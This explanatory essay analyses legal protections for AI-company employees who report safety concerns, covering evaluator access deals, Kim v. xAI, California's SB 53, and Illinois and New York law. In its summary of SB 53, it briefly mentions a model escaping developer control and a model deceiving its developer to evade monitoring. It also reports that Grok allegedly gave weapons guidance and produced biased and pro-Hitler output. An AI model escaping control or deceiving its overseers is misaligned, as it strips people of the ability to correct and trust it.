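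The Right to Warn signatories asked in 2024 for a channel to an independent expert organisation, and there is a good case for protecting one. An evaluator can judge technical evidence that an attorney general's office might not understand. If the evaluator already works inside the company, it can also check whether an employee has misunderstood something before anyone involves the government.

But an evaluator cannot order a company to stop, and it depends on the company for access. Legislators would also have to decide which organisations qualify. A law that protected reports to any "AI safety organisation" might protect an employee who gave trade secrets to a group with no experience of protecting them, or with close ties to a competitor. People in this field often change jobs, which makes informal contact easy and makes companies nervous about it. Balesni helped found Apollo Research,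 another evaluator, before he joined OpenAI, and Greenblatt has moved from Redwood to METR.

A narrower law could protect employees who speak to an evaluator their company has engaged, provided they keep to matters within the evaluator's assignment. Anthropic adopted something similar as a company rule in October 2026. It gave METR staff "employee-like access" and told its employees to share information with them, except in certain categories, such as model architectures, that it considered especially likely to leak. Under this rule, employees at least know what they may share, and Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI for the same clarity. However, the exception would have covered much of what worried them, because they feared that new architectures would hide a model's reasoning.

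On 12 September Altman pledged that OpenAI would give independent evaluators access like that of an employee, and on 16 November the company announced pilot agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, Apollo's terms require the team to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a repost of an NPR report. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more employees.

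The terms also limit what Apollo can publish. According to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can use information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. OpenAI can request redactions to protect confidential information, but not simply because a finding makes it look bad. These terms give Apollo some independence and protect OpenAI from having mistaken gossip published. They are much less useful to a frightened employee. If she isn't on the approved list, she can't discuss a concern with Apollo in any depth without the company finding out, so this channel is less private for her than OpenAI's own hotline.

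In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained publicly that OpenAI was not giving Apollo the access it had promised and was treating part of one model's training as the whole scope of the assessment. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the access, which was only an initial level, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither named a specific request that OpenAI had refused, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026).

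### What a company policy can do without a statute

A company can protect reports that the law does not cover. If the evaluator in version A worked at OpenAI, her warning would probably count as an AI safety concern under the company's January 2026 policy, even though nobody has broken a law and her report fails the subject-matter requirements of section 1102.5 and Sarbanes-Oxley. The policy forbids retaliation for such reports. Anthropic's published policy would cover her only if she could describe the problem as a breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy.

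Her difficulty begins when the supervisor fires her the next day. AIWI explains that an internal policy gives employees no enforceable rights unless the policy expressly creates them and the employment contract doesn't disclaim them. American technology companies' contracts usually say that employment is at will. She can complain to the human resources department, the legal team or the hotline, but all three belong to the company that dismissed her.

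Companies sometimes change their policies without a court order. OpenAI dropped its ban on criticism within days of the first press reports, faster than any lawsuit could have forced it to. It had good reason to, since it competes for researchers who can easily work elsewhere. But publicity helps only when someone has already spoken out, and a company that changes its rules under pressure can change them again. Korbak and colleagues complain that OpenAI dismissed them for conduct that had been normal a month earlier.

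A published commitment can also expose a company to legal action by the government. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies. It also accuses the company of refusing to give investigators detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. The suit would not give a dismissed employee her job back, but it relies on general statutes about unfair business practices and public nuisance rather than on AI law. If the state wins, more safety failures may turn out to violate existing law, and employees who report them would have a better claim under section 1102.5.

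The suit also shows why governments need to hear from employees. The state alleges that its subpoenas produced little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. Someone who worked on the incidents could tell investigators which records to ask for.

The most promising reform within the company is an internal audit function that reports to the board instead of to senior management. Jonas Schuett, who studies AI governance, proposed this in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024). Banks and other large companies already have such departments, which check whether their risk controls work. Schuett suggests that an AI company's auditors could also be a contact point for whistleblowers.

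In the test case, the evaluator would send her findings to both her supervisor and the auditors. The auditors would not work for the supervisor or the legal team, and they could tell the directors about the model before its release. The board could also require the auditors to review any planned dismissal of someone who had recently raised a safety concern. At OpenAI, such a review might have produced the written reasons that the three researchers say they never received.

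Schuett acknowledges that internal auditors add friction and that senior managers can compromise their independence. A company racing to release its next model may resent that friction just when it most needs the audit. The directors may also side with the executives, and the evaluator could then challenge her dismissal outside the company only if a statute allowed it.

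## Kim v. xAI: a lawsuit resting on warnings to supervisors

Devin Kim is asking a California court to make an AI developer pay for dismissing an engineer who raised safety concerns at work, which a company's own policy cannot do. Kim worked at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which makes the Grok chatbot. He sued xAI and its owner, SpaceX, in Santa Clara County on 9 June 2026, three days before SpaceX planned to start selling shares to the public. He relies mainly on section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which covers reports to supervisors only if they concern a breach of law. Most of his warnings were about danger, so his lawyers have to show that he was also reporting something illegal.

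### Kim's account

Nearly everything known about the dispute comes from Kim's side, and no court has tested it. *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), by his lawyers at Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, sets out his allegations. He joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about thirty employees, after asking both a co-founder and Dan Hendrycks, the company's safety adviser, how it approached safety. He built the platform that thousands of workers later used to collect training data. In December 2024 xAI promoted him to lead a team building research tools, and he began reporting to Jimmy Ba, another co-founder.

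Kim says he gave these warnings over the next nine months:

| Date | Warning | People he says he told |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Safety had too few resources after the release of Grok's image generator | Hendrycks and Ba |
| January 2025 | Grok could give usable guidance on making bombs or biological weapons | Hendrycks and Ba |
| Summer 2025 | Grok was biased and treated racial groups differently | Ba |
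| July 2025 | Grok needed stronger tests for biological risks and training to refuse dangerous questions | Keiran Paster, who led a research team |
| August and September 2025 | A written report found racial discrimination in the model | The legal department, Ba, the head of model development and later Musk |

Ba allegedly replied that "AI safety is useless" and showed no concern when Kim said Grok might help someone develop anthrax. Kim says Musk expected the company to obey the law and test its models properly. Kim therefore presents his complaints partly as reports that his supervisor was ignoring Musk's instructions.

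In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler on the social network X, and xAI blamed bad code. Kim moved to the safety team full-time that month. On Friday 12 September he updated Musk on his work on bias, which he and Hendrycks planned to demonstrate the following week. On Monday evening Ba took Kim to an interview room, told him the safety project was "not working out" and dismissed him. Kim phoned Hendrycks during the meeting, and Hendrycks objected that the dismissal had no basis. Later that night Hendrycks told Kim that Ba had kept changing his reason for it. Kim wrote to Musk to ask for his job back but got no answer.

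If Ba did keep changing his reason for dismissing Kim, that would be useful evidence of retaliation, but the complaint gives few details. Kim's lawyers allege that Ba made and withdrew several false accusations when he dismissed Kim, but they don't say what the accusations were. Their account of Ba's later explanations depends on Hendrycks. He co-founded the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that named Kim its president shortly before the lawsuit, so xAI could argue that Hendrycks is not a neutral witness.

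Kim makes five claims. Two are for retaliation under the Labor Code, one is for wrongful discharge in violation of public policy, and one is under California's unfair competition law. In the fifth, he alleges that xAI broke its implied duty of good faith by dismissing him partly to stop his equity from vesting. He wants compensation for lost earnings and emotional distress, punitive damages, and legal costs, but doesn't specify an amount or expressly ask for his job back.

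### The company's response

xAI and SpaceX did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Musk’s xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns*. Ba had left xAI in February 2026 to return to the University of Toronto, as Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?* notes.

The closest thing to a public response came on 16 October, when Kim and Gabriela Castillo Madrid, a senior manager of government affairs representing SpaceX, testified before the New York City Council. Kim said that only three of the company's 200 technical employees had worked on safety training while he was there, according to BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*. Castillo Madrid said under oath that she was unaware of Kim's dismissal or allegations. Kang (2026) reports in *xAI Safety* that the Council's Speaker, Julie Menin, told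 reporters afterwards that she believed Castillo Madrid was lying.

Castillo Madrid's answer neither admits nor denies anything in the lawsuit, but it is still odd, because SpaceX had time to prepare. The Council had issued a subpoena and threatened court action after the company missed an earlier hearing, according to Swissinfo's *Nueva York considera «inaceptables» las explicaciones de SpaceX sobre los riesgos*. Kim's testimony was a report to the government, but it can't have been why xAI dismissed him, because he gave it 13 months later.

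News coverage since June has not mentioned a ruling, a settlement or a request to send Kim's case to private arbitration. SpaceX has sought arbitration in another case, brought in 2024 by eight engineers it dismissed after they wrote or helped to write an open letter criticising Musk's sexual remarks. On 10 November 2026 the Ninth Circuit let them stay in open court despite the arbitration agreements they signed, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Engineers Fired After Calling Out Elon Musk's Sexual Remarks*. The judges relied on a 2022 federal law about sexual assault and harassment. Kim doesn't allege that anyone harassed him, so that law probably wouldn't help him if he signed a similar agreement. If his case went to arbitration, other AI employees might never learn how the arbitrator applied section 1102.5 to safety warnings.

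### Why telling a supervisor is enough

Kim's claim doesn't depend on whether he contacted a regulator, because section 1102.5 covers reports to anyone with authority over the employee, or to another employee with authority to investigate the violation. Ba was Kim's direct supervisor, Musk plainly had authority over Kim too, and xAI's head of legal could presumably investigate a breach of law. Paul Somers, by contrast, lost his claim in *Digital Realty* because he had told only senior management.

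It is less clear that the section covers Kim's warnings to Hendrycks. The section requires the recipient to have either authority over the employee or the power to investigate or correct a violation. Kim's lawyers describe Hendrycks as xAI's safety adviser and as a member of its staff and safety team, but they don't say whether he had either. This should matter little for the warnings that Kim also gave to Ba.

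Section 1102.5 also forbids an employer from punishing someone because it believes he may disclose a violation. So if what Kim was about to disclose was a protected subject, xAI could not escape liability merely by dismissing him before his demonstration. The section applies even when such reporting is part of the employee's job, as it was for Kim once he joined the safety team.

xAI might argue that Kim told Ba nothing new. Ba had heard similar warnings from Hendrycks, and after July 2025 anyone who followed the news knew that Grok had serious problems. The Supreme Court of California largely closed off this defence in *People ex rel. Garcia-Brower v. Kolla's, Inc.* (2023). A nightclub bartender had complained to the owner that she had not received her wages for three shifts. The owner threatened to report her to the immigration authorities and dismissed her. A lower court held that she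 had not "disclosed" anything because the owner already knew about the wages. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that an employee can disclose a violation to someone who already knows about it.

The bartender's case matters for AI evaluators because their managers often see the same test results. In the nuclear case of David Sanders, the Ninth Circuit refused to protect a manager's objection partly because his company already knew about the problem. A California employee who raises a concern her employer already knows about is better protected, as long as she reasonably believes that it involves a breach of law.

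### Proving the reason for the dismissal

California law also makes it easier for an employee to prove that a dismissal was retaliatory. Under section 1102.6, the employee must show that his protected report probably contributed to the dismissal. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed him anyway for legitimate, independent reasons.

Some courts nevertheless kept using an older test, which required the employee to show that the employer's stated reason was a pretext. Wallen Lawson, who looked after PPG's paint in Lowe's stores, lost in a federal trial court under that test. He said his supervisor had told him to tint slow-selling paint to unpopular shades so PPG wouldn't have to buy it back. Lawson complained to the company's hotline, and PPG later dismissed him, citing poor performance. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.* (2022),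 the Supreme Court of California held that section 1102.6 sets the test, so an employee doesn't have to prove that the employer's reason was false.

If a jury finds that Kim's reports contributed to his dismissal but thinks there is a 60% chance that xAI would have dismissed him anyway, xAI loses, because 60% is well short of clear and convincing evidence. The reason Ba allegedly gave may not help xAI either. If the "safety project" consisted largely of protected reports, xAI would struggle to show that the project's failure was an independent reason to dismiss him.

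This test helps an employee only after he shows that the law protects his report. Kim must first show that he had reasonable cause to believe he was disclosing a violation, which is the harder part of his case.

### From an unsafe model to an unlawful act

Near the start of the complaint, Kim's lawyers allege that he repeatedly warned that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" it would break the law, in ways ranging from promoting discrimination to spreading weapons of mass destruction. On this view, a warning about weak safeguards is also a warning about the legal violations likely to follow.

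The law's wording makes this difficult, because section 1102.5 refers to information that "discloses a violation", and xAI can argue that a prediction about what the company will do doesn't disclose one. The strength of that argument depends partly on how soon the violation was expected. If an engineer warns that a model will start giving illegal advice when it launches tomorrow, it would be strange to protect him only once it has launched. A complaint that the safety team has too few staff is much harder to connect to a violation.

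For the weapons warnings, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight cites a federal criminal statute on sharing information about explosives and weapons of mass destruction. The firm says Kim understood that Grok would give such information to users whom xAI "knew or had reason to know" intended violence. But the provision it cites applies only if the person sharing the information knows that the recipient intends to use it for a violent federal crime.

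An invented example shows why the difference matters. Suppose Grok has 100 million conversations a month, and in one of every ten million, someone planning an attack asks for help. xAI could expect about ten such conversations a month, and without safeguards it would almost certainly help an attacker. Yet it might not know which users were dangerous. The near-certainty of helping an attacker is a strong reason for better safeguards, but it doesn't necessarily show that xAI has committed this crime.

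Kim doesn't have to prove that xAI committed the crime, however. He needs only reasonable cause to believe that he was reporting a violation, and a court might forgive an engineer for misunderstanding what a company must know to violate a criminal statute. But the complaint mostly describes him asking for more resources, better tests and stronger safeguards. Messages from 2025 in which he called Grok's behaviour illegal would strengthen his case considerably.

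His report on discrimination seems better documented, since he put it in writing and sent it to the legal department. For this report, his lawyers cite a passage in California's Government Code which states that AI systems should not discriminate and that the technology needs "proactive guardrails" against risks that include bioterrorism. The passage expresses a policy, but the part they quote doesn't require a private company to do anything specific. Kim would have a stronger case if he could point to a use of Grok that an ordinary discrimination law covers, such as an employer using it to choose between job applicants.

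The consumer protection claims are more promising. Kim's lawyers say he believed that xAI was misleading customers by presenting Grok as safe, unbiased and accurate. A company that advertises a safeguard it doesn't have may be breaking the law even if nobody has yet misused its product. But the complaint quotes no such advertisement and doesn't describe Kim raising the company's advertising with Ba. His lawyers also invoke the unfair competition law, which forbids "unfair" business practices as well as unlawful ones. If any careless release could count as unfair, section 1102.5 would cover nearly every safety complaint, and a court has good reason to resist that reading.

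Kim's clearest allegation of lawbreaking may not help him. He alleges that in August 2025 Ba misrepresented a coding model to avoid testing that European Union law required, until Musk intervened. Kim doesn't say in the complaint that he reported this to anyone. Section 1102.5 also refers to state and federal statutes and local, state and federal rules, not to foreign law.

A verdict for Kim would not bind other courts, so other employees would learn much more from a ruling on appeal. Until then, an AI employee in California has reason to name a law when she warns her supervisor. Naming one protects her but could make the warning less useful. An evaluator who writes that a model needs another week of testing may get a technical answer. If she adds that releasing it could be a federal crime, her manager may send the message to the legal department and stop discussing the problem with her.

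### The gap in section 1102.5

The Institute for Law & AI regards the lack of protection for reports about serious risks that break no law as the most important gap in section 1102.5. The employment law firm Blumenthal Nordrehaug Bhowmik DeBlouw's web page *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns* gives the wrong impression by stating that the section covers threats to public health or safety as well as violations of law. An employee who relied on that could lose her job over a report that the section doesn't protect.

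Protecting only reports of suspected lawbreaking has advantages. Employers can look up their legal duties, and courts are used to deciding whether someone had grounds to suspect a breach. Courts have less experience deciding whether a model's answers about pathogens are dangerous. But this limit works well only where the law already forbids most of the serious dangers, as in nuclear power. Kim's lawyers, by contrast, had to build their argument from laws on explosives, consumer protection and general AI policy.

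Legislators could close the gap by protecting reports of serious danger directly. They could also impose safety duties on AI companies, since section 1102.5 already protects employees who report breaches of state law. SB 53, California's frontier AI law, took effect only after Kim's dismissal.

### The test case after Kim

In version A, the evaluator has told the right person, her supervisor, and after *Kolla's* it doesn't matter whether he had already seen her results. Being fired the next day would also help her show that the report contributed to her dismissal.

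She would probably still lose under section 1102.5. Although her company has broken no law, she needs only reasonable cause to believe that it has. But she would have to identify a law that she could reasonably think it was breaking. If the company hasn't released the model, it hasn't given weapons information to anyone outside. If it has, she faces the same difficulty as Kim over what the company knew about its users. Her chances would improve if the company had told customers that the model refused such requests, and she had warned her supervisor that this was false.

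The Government Code passage that Kim's lawyers cite could support a separate public-policy claim. It mentions bioterrorism, so it fits the evaluator's warning better than most existing laws do. A court might still decide that a general statement about the need for guardrails doesn't establish a policy firm enough to limit an employer's power to fire someone.

In version B, her report to a government body fails for the same reason. It also carries a legal risk that she would avoid by telling only her supervisor, because her test results may contain trade secrets. Since 2016, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer. The Institute for Law & AI explains that this immunity applies only if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. If she suspects a danger but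 no violation, she could lose her job and be sued over what she told the government.

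## California's frontier AI law, SB 53: both channels protected, for few employees and extreme risks

On 1 January 2026, three and a half months after xAI dismissed Devin Kim, California began to protect some AI employees who warn of dangers even when no law has been broken. The protection comes from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, which Digital Policy Alert's *Worker protection regulation in Act on frontier artificial intelligence models* lists as in force from that date. SB 53 protects reports made internally or to the government, but only if they come from certain employees and concern sufficiently large dangers.

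SB 53 applies to frontier developers, companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It puts extra duties on large frontier developers, whose revenue, combined with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. In January 2026 the only publicly known frontier developers were OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI counted as large, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. That list is probably out of date, partly because xAI now has to count the revenue of its owner, SpaceX. Federal law takes precedence over SB 53, so Congress could override it.

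### Who can report a danger, and to whom

SB 53 names four protected recipients:

- the California Attorney General
- a federal authority
- a person with authority over the employee
- another covered employee who has authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem

Covered employees are those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". For this purpose, such incidents include theft of a model's weights (the numbers learned in training) that causes injury or property loss, and harm from a catastrophic risk. They also include a model escaping control and injuring someone, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely.

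The Institute for Law & AI thinks a court may have to decide how many employees SB 53 covers. A broad reading could include much of a company's staff, since everyone in information security helps prevent the theft of model weights, while a narrow reading could include only the safety team members who work on catastrophic risks.

SB 53 protects reports only to the recipients it lists. Section 1102.5 protects an employee who tells any colleague with power to investigate, but SB 53 requires that colleague to be a covered employee as well. A company lawyer or human resources officer who handles complaints may not be covered, so telling a supervisor is safer. The Institute doubts that "a federal authority" includes members of Congress. The list also omits journalists and outside evaluators, so it would not cover the conversations with METR that preceded OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026.

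### Danger and breach

A covered employee can report either of two subjects. One is a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must cause the harm in one of three ways:

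- by giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- by escaping the control of its developer or user

The law excludes some risks, including those from lawful federal government activity and from a model repeating information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form. It also doesn't count a fall in a company's share price as property damage.

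The act also protects reports of violations of the act itself. It prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, except statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Large developers must also publish a framework for managing these risks and comply with it. They can therefore no longer lawfully release a model in violation of a safety policy that is part of their framework.

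Section 1102.5 already protects any employee who reports such a breach, whatever her job, because it covers reports that a company has broken state law. This may help more people than the protection for danger reports. Leopold Aschenbrenner, for example, says OpenAI gave him a warning for sending its board a memo about weak security. Large developers must now describe in their frameworks how they protect unreleased model weights from theft. To be protected, someone who sent a similar memo today would need good grounds to believe that the company wasn't following its published practices, but wouldn't have to predict how many people a theft might hurt.

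### The anonymous channel

Large frontier developers must give covered employees a way to report either subject anonymously inside the company. Each month, the company must tell the person who made the report how its investigation is going and what it has done in response. To do this without learning the person's name, the company needs something like an online mailbox that both sides can write to.

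At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. If an employee accuses one of them of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share the report with that person, but SB 53 doesn't expressly forbid sharing it. Nor does the law expressly stop an accused officer's subordinates from handling the complaint. The quarterly schedule may also be too slow. If directors are briefed on 31 March and an evaluator reports a dangerous model on 1 April, they may not hear about it until the end of June, after the model's release.

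The Institute for Law & AI expects that companies will often be able to work out who made a report, and SB 53 doesn't expressly forbid them to try. If a report describes a test that only three people ran, for example, the company can narrow the source to those three. The Institute also found that an employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she had reasonable cause to believe it. A sincere employee with weak evidence could therefore use the channel properly, be identified, and have no claim under SB 53 if the company dismissed her.

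Every frontier developer must tell covered employees about their rights. It can display a permanent notice at work and make sure new and remote staff receive the same information, or it can send each covered employee a written notice every year and have them acknowledge it. The annual notice would be more useful to employees because the company would have to decide whom it regards as covered, a decision it can mostly avoid with a poster.

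### Where each report goes

| Route | What the recipient must do | What the recipient may do |
|---|---|---|
| Covered employee to her supervisor | Nothing specific, but the company must not retaliate | Fix the problem, pass it on or ignore it |
| Covered employee to a large developer's anonymous channel | Update her monthly and inform officers and directors quarterly | Decide that no action is needed |
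| Covered employee to the Attorney General | Refer hotline calls to the appropriate authority and summarise reviewed reports each year | Pass the report to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies, and sue a large developer that has broken the act |
| Frontier developer to the Office of Emergency Services, after an incident | Review the report and summarise reviewed incidents each year | Pass it to the same bodies |

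SB 53 lets covered employees report dangers through the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a September hearing, the Attorney General must refer calls to the appropriate government authority for review and possible investigation. The caller's identity must stay confidential during the initial review. The Institute's claim that the government channels carry no confidentiality requirement is therefore too strong.

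The employee has less protection when the Attorney General shares her report with another body. Before sharing it, the Attorney General must "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. That list doesn't include the employee's identity, although SB 53 does protect her confidentiality in the Attorney General's annual summary.

If the report shows that a large developer has violated SB 53, only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Smaller frontier developers face no such penalty. If the report shows a danger but no violation, the Institute for Law & AI sees no clear mandate for the Attorney General to intervene. The act also doesn't require the Attorney General to answer the employee, who may therefore hear less from the state than from her company's anonymous channel.

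A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Most of these incidents involve harm that has already happened, but a covered employee can report a danger before anyone is hurt.

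Members of the public can also report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, but SB 53 doesn't protect an employee who reports a danger to it. She would be protected only if she reasonably believed she was also reporting a violation of law, because section 1102.5 covers such reports to any government agency. In an undated guide for company lawyers, Gray and Noveroske wrote that the office had not yet released its official reporting system and was offering contact details in the meantime.

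The public will see little of how employees use SB 53. Employees' reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act, and the Attorney General's annual summaries, which begin in 2027, must be anonymous and aggregated. California's November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI is based on general statutes, so it doesn't test SB 53.

### Engineers, contractors and smaller disasters

Kim's time at xAI shows that SB 53's protection can depend on an employee's duties. If the law had been in force, it would probably have covered him after he joined the safety team full-time in July 2025. But he says he had already warned in January that Grok could give usable guidance on biological weapons. At that time he led a team building research tools, so xAI could have argued that he wasn't responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents.

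SB 53 does not protect contractors or the staff of outside evaluators, although the Institute notes that frontier companies often use contractors to test models for dangerous behaviour. A contractor who has worked full-time for one company for a long time might persuade a court that she is an employee.

The safety executive OpenAI dismissed in January 2026 had warned that the company's safeguards against child exploitation were not effective enough. That harm doesn't seem to fit any of the three listed causes, regardless of how many children it affected. To be protected, she would have needed to point to a breach of law instead.

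The law's list of causes also excludes some disasters with many deaths. Suppose a criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital network, and 200 patients die. The rule on cyberattacks would not count this risk as catastrophic, because a human directed the attack. The Institute for Law & AI adds that a model could threaten hundreds of lives through separate events at different times, without any "single incident".

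The threshold is hard to apply even to a cause the law lists. An evaluator can measure how often a model gives dangerous answers, but not how many people would die from them. She could easily defend an estimate above 50 deaths for a contagious disease, but might struggle to do so for a poison that an attacker has to deliver to each victim. She needs only reasonable cause for her belief, but the Institute worries that the threshold will still deter people from reporting.

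### Why the drafters narrowed it

In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection considered a draft of SB 53 that protected every employee of a large developer, as well as outside organisations that helped a developer assess catastrophic risk, and their staff. By September legislators had narrowed the bill to "address opposition concerns", in the committee's words. They removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, tightened definitions and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Two industry groups opposed the bill, and three more opposed it unless legislators amended it.

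The July draft was narrower in requiring a risk to more than 100 people, but broader in counting harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct" and in covering models that merely assisted in a cyberattack.

The committee justified listing particular dangers by their marginal risk, meaning the risk that AI adds beyond what society already accepts from older technologies. A search engine can direct someone to information about deadly pathogens, but a frontier model can combine that information and guide the person through making one. The Legislature also wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

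Marginal risk is a sensible basis for deciding which companies must write safety frameworks, but a weaker reason for limiting whistleblower protection, which burdens a company much less than writing and following a framework. It also doesn't justify protecting an evaluator who reports a listed danger but not an engineer who works alongside them. The Institute sees one advantage in the limit, since the people responsible for these risks are probably best placed to judge them. But the reasonable cause standard already excludes poorly founded reports, whoever makes them.

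### Illinois

Illinois protects reports of danger without most of these limits. Its general Whistleblower Act, reprinted in part in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, protects employees in any job. They need only a good-faith belief in a substantial and specific danger, with no minimum number of victims. The Act covers reports to government agencies, supervisors, senior officers and board members. The protection for internal reports dates from January 2025, according to Vedder Price's *Expanded Employee Whistleblower Protections Are in Effect in Illinois*. An employee who wins can receive a $10,000 civil penalty, and the state's attorney general can also enforce the Act, according to the National Law Review.

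The governor of Illinois signed the state's new AI law on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its whistleblower section closely follows California's, including the definition of a covered employee and the catastrophic-risk threshold. SB 53 already required the same anonymous internal channel as the Illinois law, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents the channel as an advance on California's law.

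For reports of danger, the new section adds little to the general Act, which covers more people and smaller harms. It does extend protection to reports made to the state's emergency management agency, and it forbids contracts that prevent protected reports. The AI law also adds a clause to the general Act that protects any employee who in good faith discloses a breach of the AI law. That clause names no recipient, so it might cover a report to a journalist or an outside evaluator, though a court could read it more narrowly. The AI law creates no right to sue, so a dismissed employee would presumably have to sue under the general Act. There will be fewer breaches to report in 2027, because the duties to publish a safety framework and undergo independent audits don't begin until 2028.

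### The test case under SB 53

SB 53 probably protects the evaluator in version A if the company is a frontier developer. Her job is testing for dangerous abilities, so she is very likely a covered employee. The law covers reports to a supervisor, and its list of dangers includes help with a biological weapon, so it doesn't matter that the company has broken no law.

The company could argue that the model's help falls short of expert level, or repeats what anyone can find online. She would be better prepared if her test records included a comparison of the model's answers with publicly available material. The company would have more difficulty arguing that an unreleased model endangers nobody, because the definition of catastrophic risk covers developing and storing a model as well as deploying it.

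She can sue under SB 53's whistleblower protections, as the National Law Review confirms. The burden of proof is as favourable to her as it is to Kim under section 1102.6. She can also ask the court for a temporary order while the case continues, and the court must consider whether her treatment would deter colleagues from using their rights. An appeal doesn't suspend the order.

That may matter more than the existing fine for retaliation, which SB 53 leaves at $10,000, or about ten minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year.

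In version B, her protection depends on which government body she chooses. SB 53 protects a report to the Attorney General or a federal authority. If she writes to the Office of Emergency Services, a state legislator or a county health department, she has no protection unless she reasonably believes that she is also reporting a breach of law. Without that belief, she would have been safer telling her supervisor. The opposite is true under a law that protects only government reports.

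A report to the Attorney General still carries some legal risk. SB 53 stops the company from enforcing a confidentiality agreement against her for making the report. But federal trade secret immunity may not cover a report of danger alone, so the company might sue her for disclosing the test results. She could respond that the lawsuit was retaliation.

Both versions assume she is an employee with a safety role. If she were a contractor, SB 53 would not protect her in either version. If she worked in sales and found the same jailbreak while preparing a demonstration, she would probably need to show reasonable cause to suspect a breach of law.

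## Must an employee go to the employer first? New York and the European Union

SB 53 lets a covered employee in California choose whether to report to her supervisor or to certain government offices. New York's general whistleblower law has an internal-first rule, under which an employee must normally go to her employer before the law protects a report to the government. The European Commission proposed a similar rule for the European Union, but the final law lets employees go straight to an authority.

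A legislature can protect internal reports without requiring them, as California has done. Dodd-Frank, as the Supreme Court reads it, doesn't require internal reports or protect employees who report only internally. New York protects internal reports and usually requires them. The worst arrangement for employees would be a law that required internal reports without protecting them, because employees would have to risk retaliation before they had any protection.

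### New York's notice rule

Section 740 of New York's Labor Law protects an employee who discloses, or threatens to disclose, an employer's activity, policy or practice to a supervisor or a public body (New York State Senate, *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, 2022). The employee must reasonably believe that the conduct breaks a law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The section doesn't set a minimum number of victims or limit protection to safety staff. It covers former employees and individual contractors, and it applies even when reporting is part of someone's job.

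The internal-first rule applies only to reports to a public body. Before making one, the employee must make a good-faith effort to bring the problem to a supervisor's attention and must give the employer a reasonable opportunity to correct it. She doesn't have to notify the employer if:

- there is an imminent and serious danger to public health or safety
- she reasonably believes that telling the supervisor would lead to the destruction of evidence or other concealment
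- the activity could reasonably be expected to endanger the welfare of a minor
- she reasonably believes that telling the supervisor would result in physical harm to her or someone else
- she reasonably believes that the supervisor already knows and will not correct the problem

The first exception is risky to rely on. Three of the others depend on what the employee reasonably believes, but the first is worded only in terms of whether there "is" an imminent and serious danger. An employer could argue that an employee who was wrong about the danger loses her protection, even if she had good grounds for her belief.

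Which supervisor she tells may also matter. The section counts as a supervisor anyone who can direct her work, and any manager with authority to correct "the violation of the law, rule or regulation" she complains of. The quoted wording does not mention dangers that break no law, so an employee reporting such a danger would be safest telling someone who directs her work.

Once an employee has met the notice rule, she can report to many public bodies, including federal, state and local agencies, courts, police officers, and legislators and their staff. She therefore doesn't lose her protection by calling the wrong office, as she might under SB 53.

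### The 2022 changes and the RAISE Act

The version of section 740 in Thomson Reuters' *Retaliatory personnel action by employers; prohibition* (2021), which applied until 25 January 2022, was much less useful than the current one to someone warning about a new technology. Apart from health care fraud, it protected only reports of an actual breach of law that also created a substantial and specific danger to the public. An employee now needs only a reasonable belief that there is either a breach of law or such a danger.

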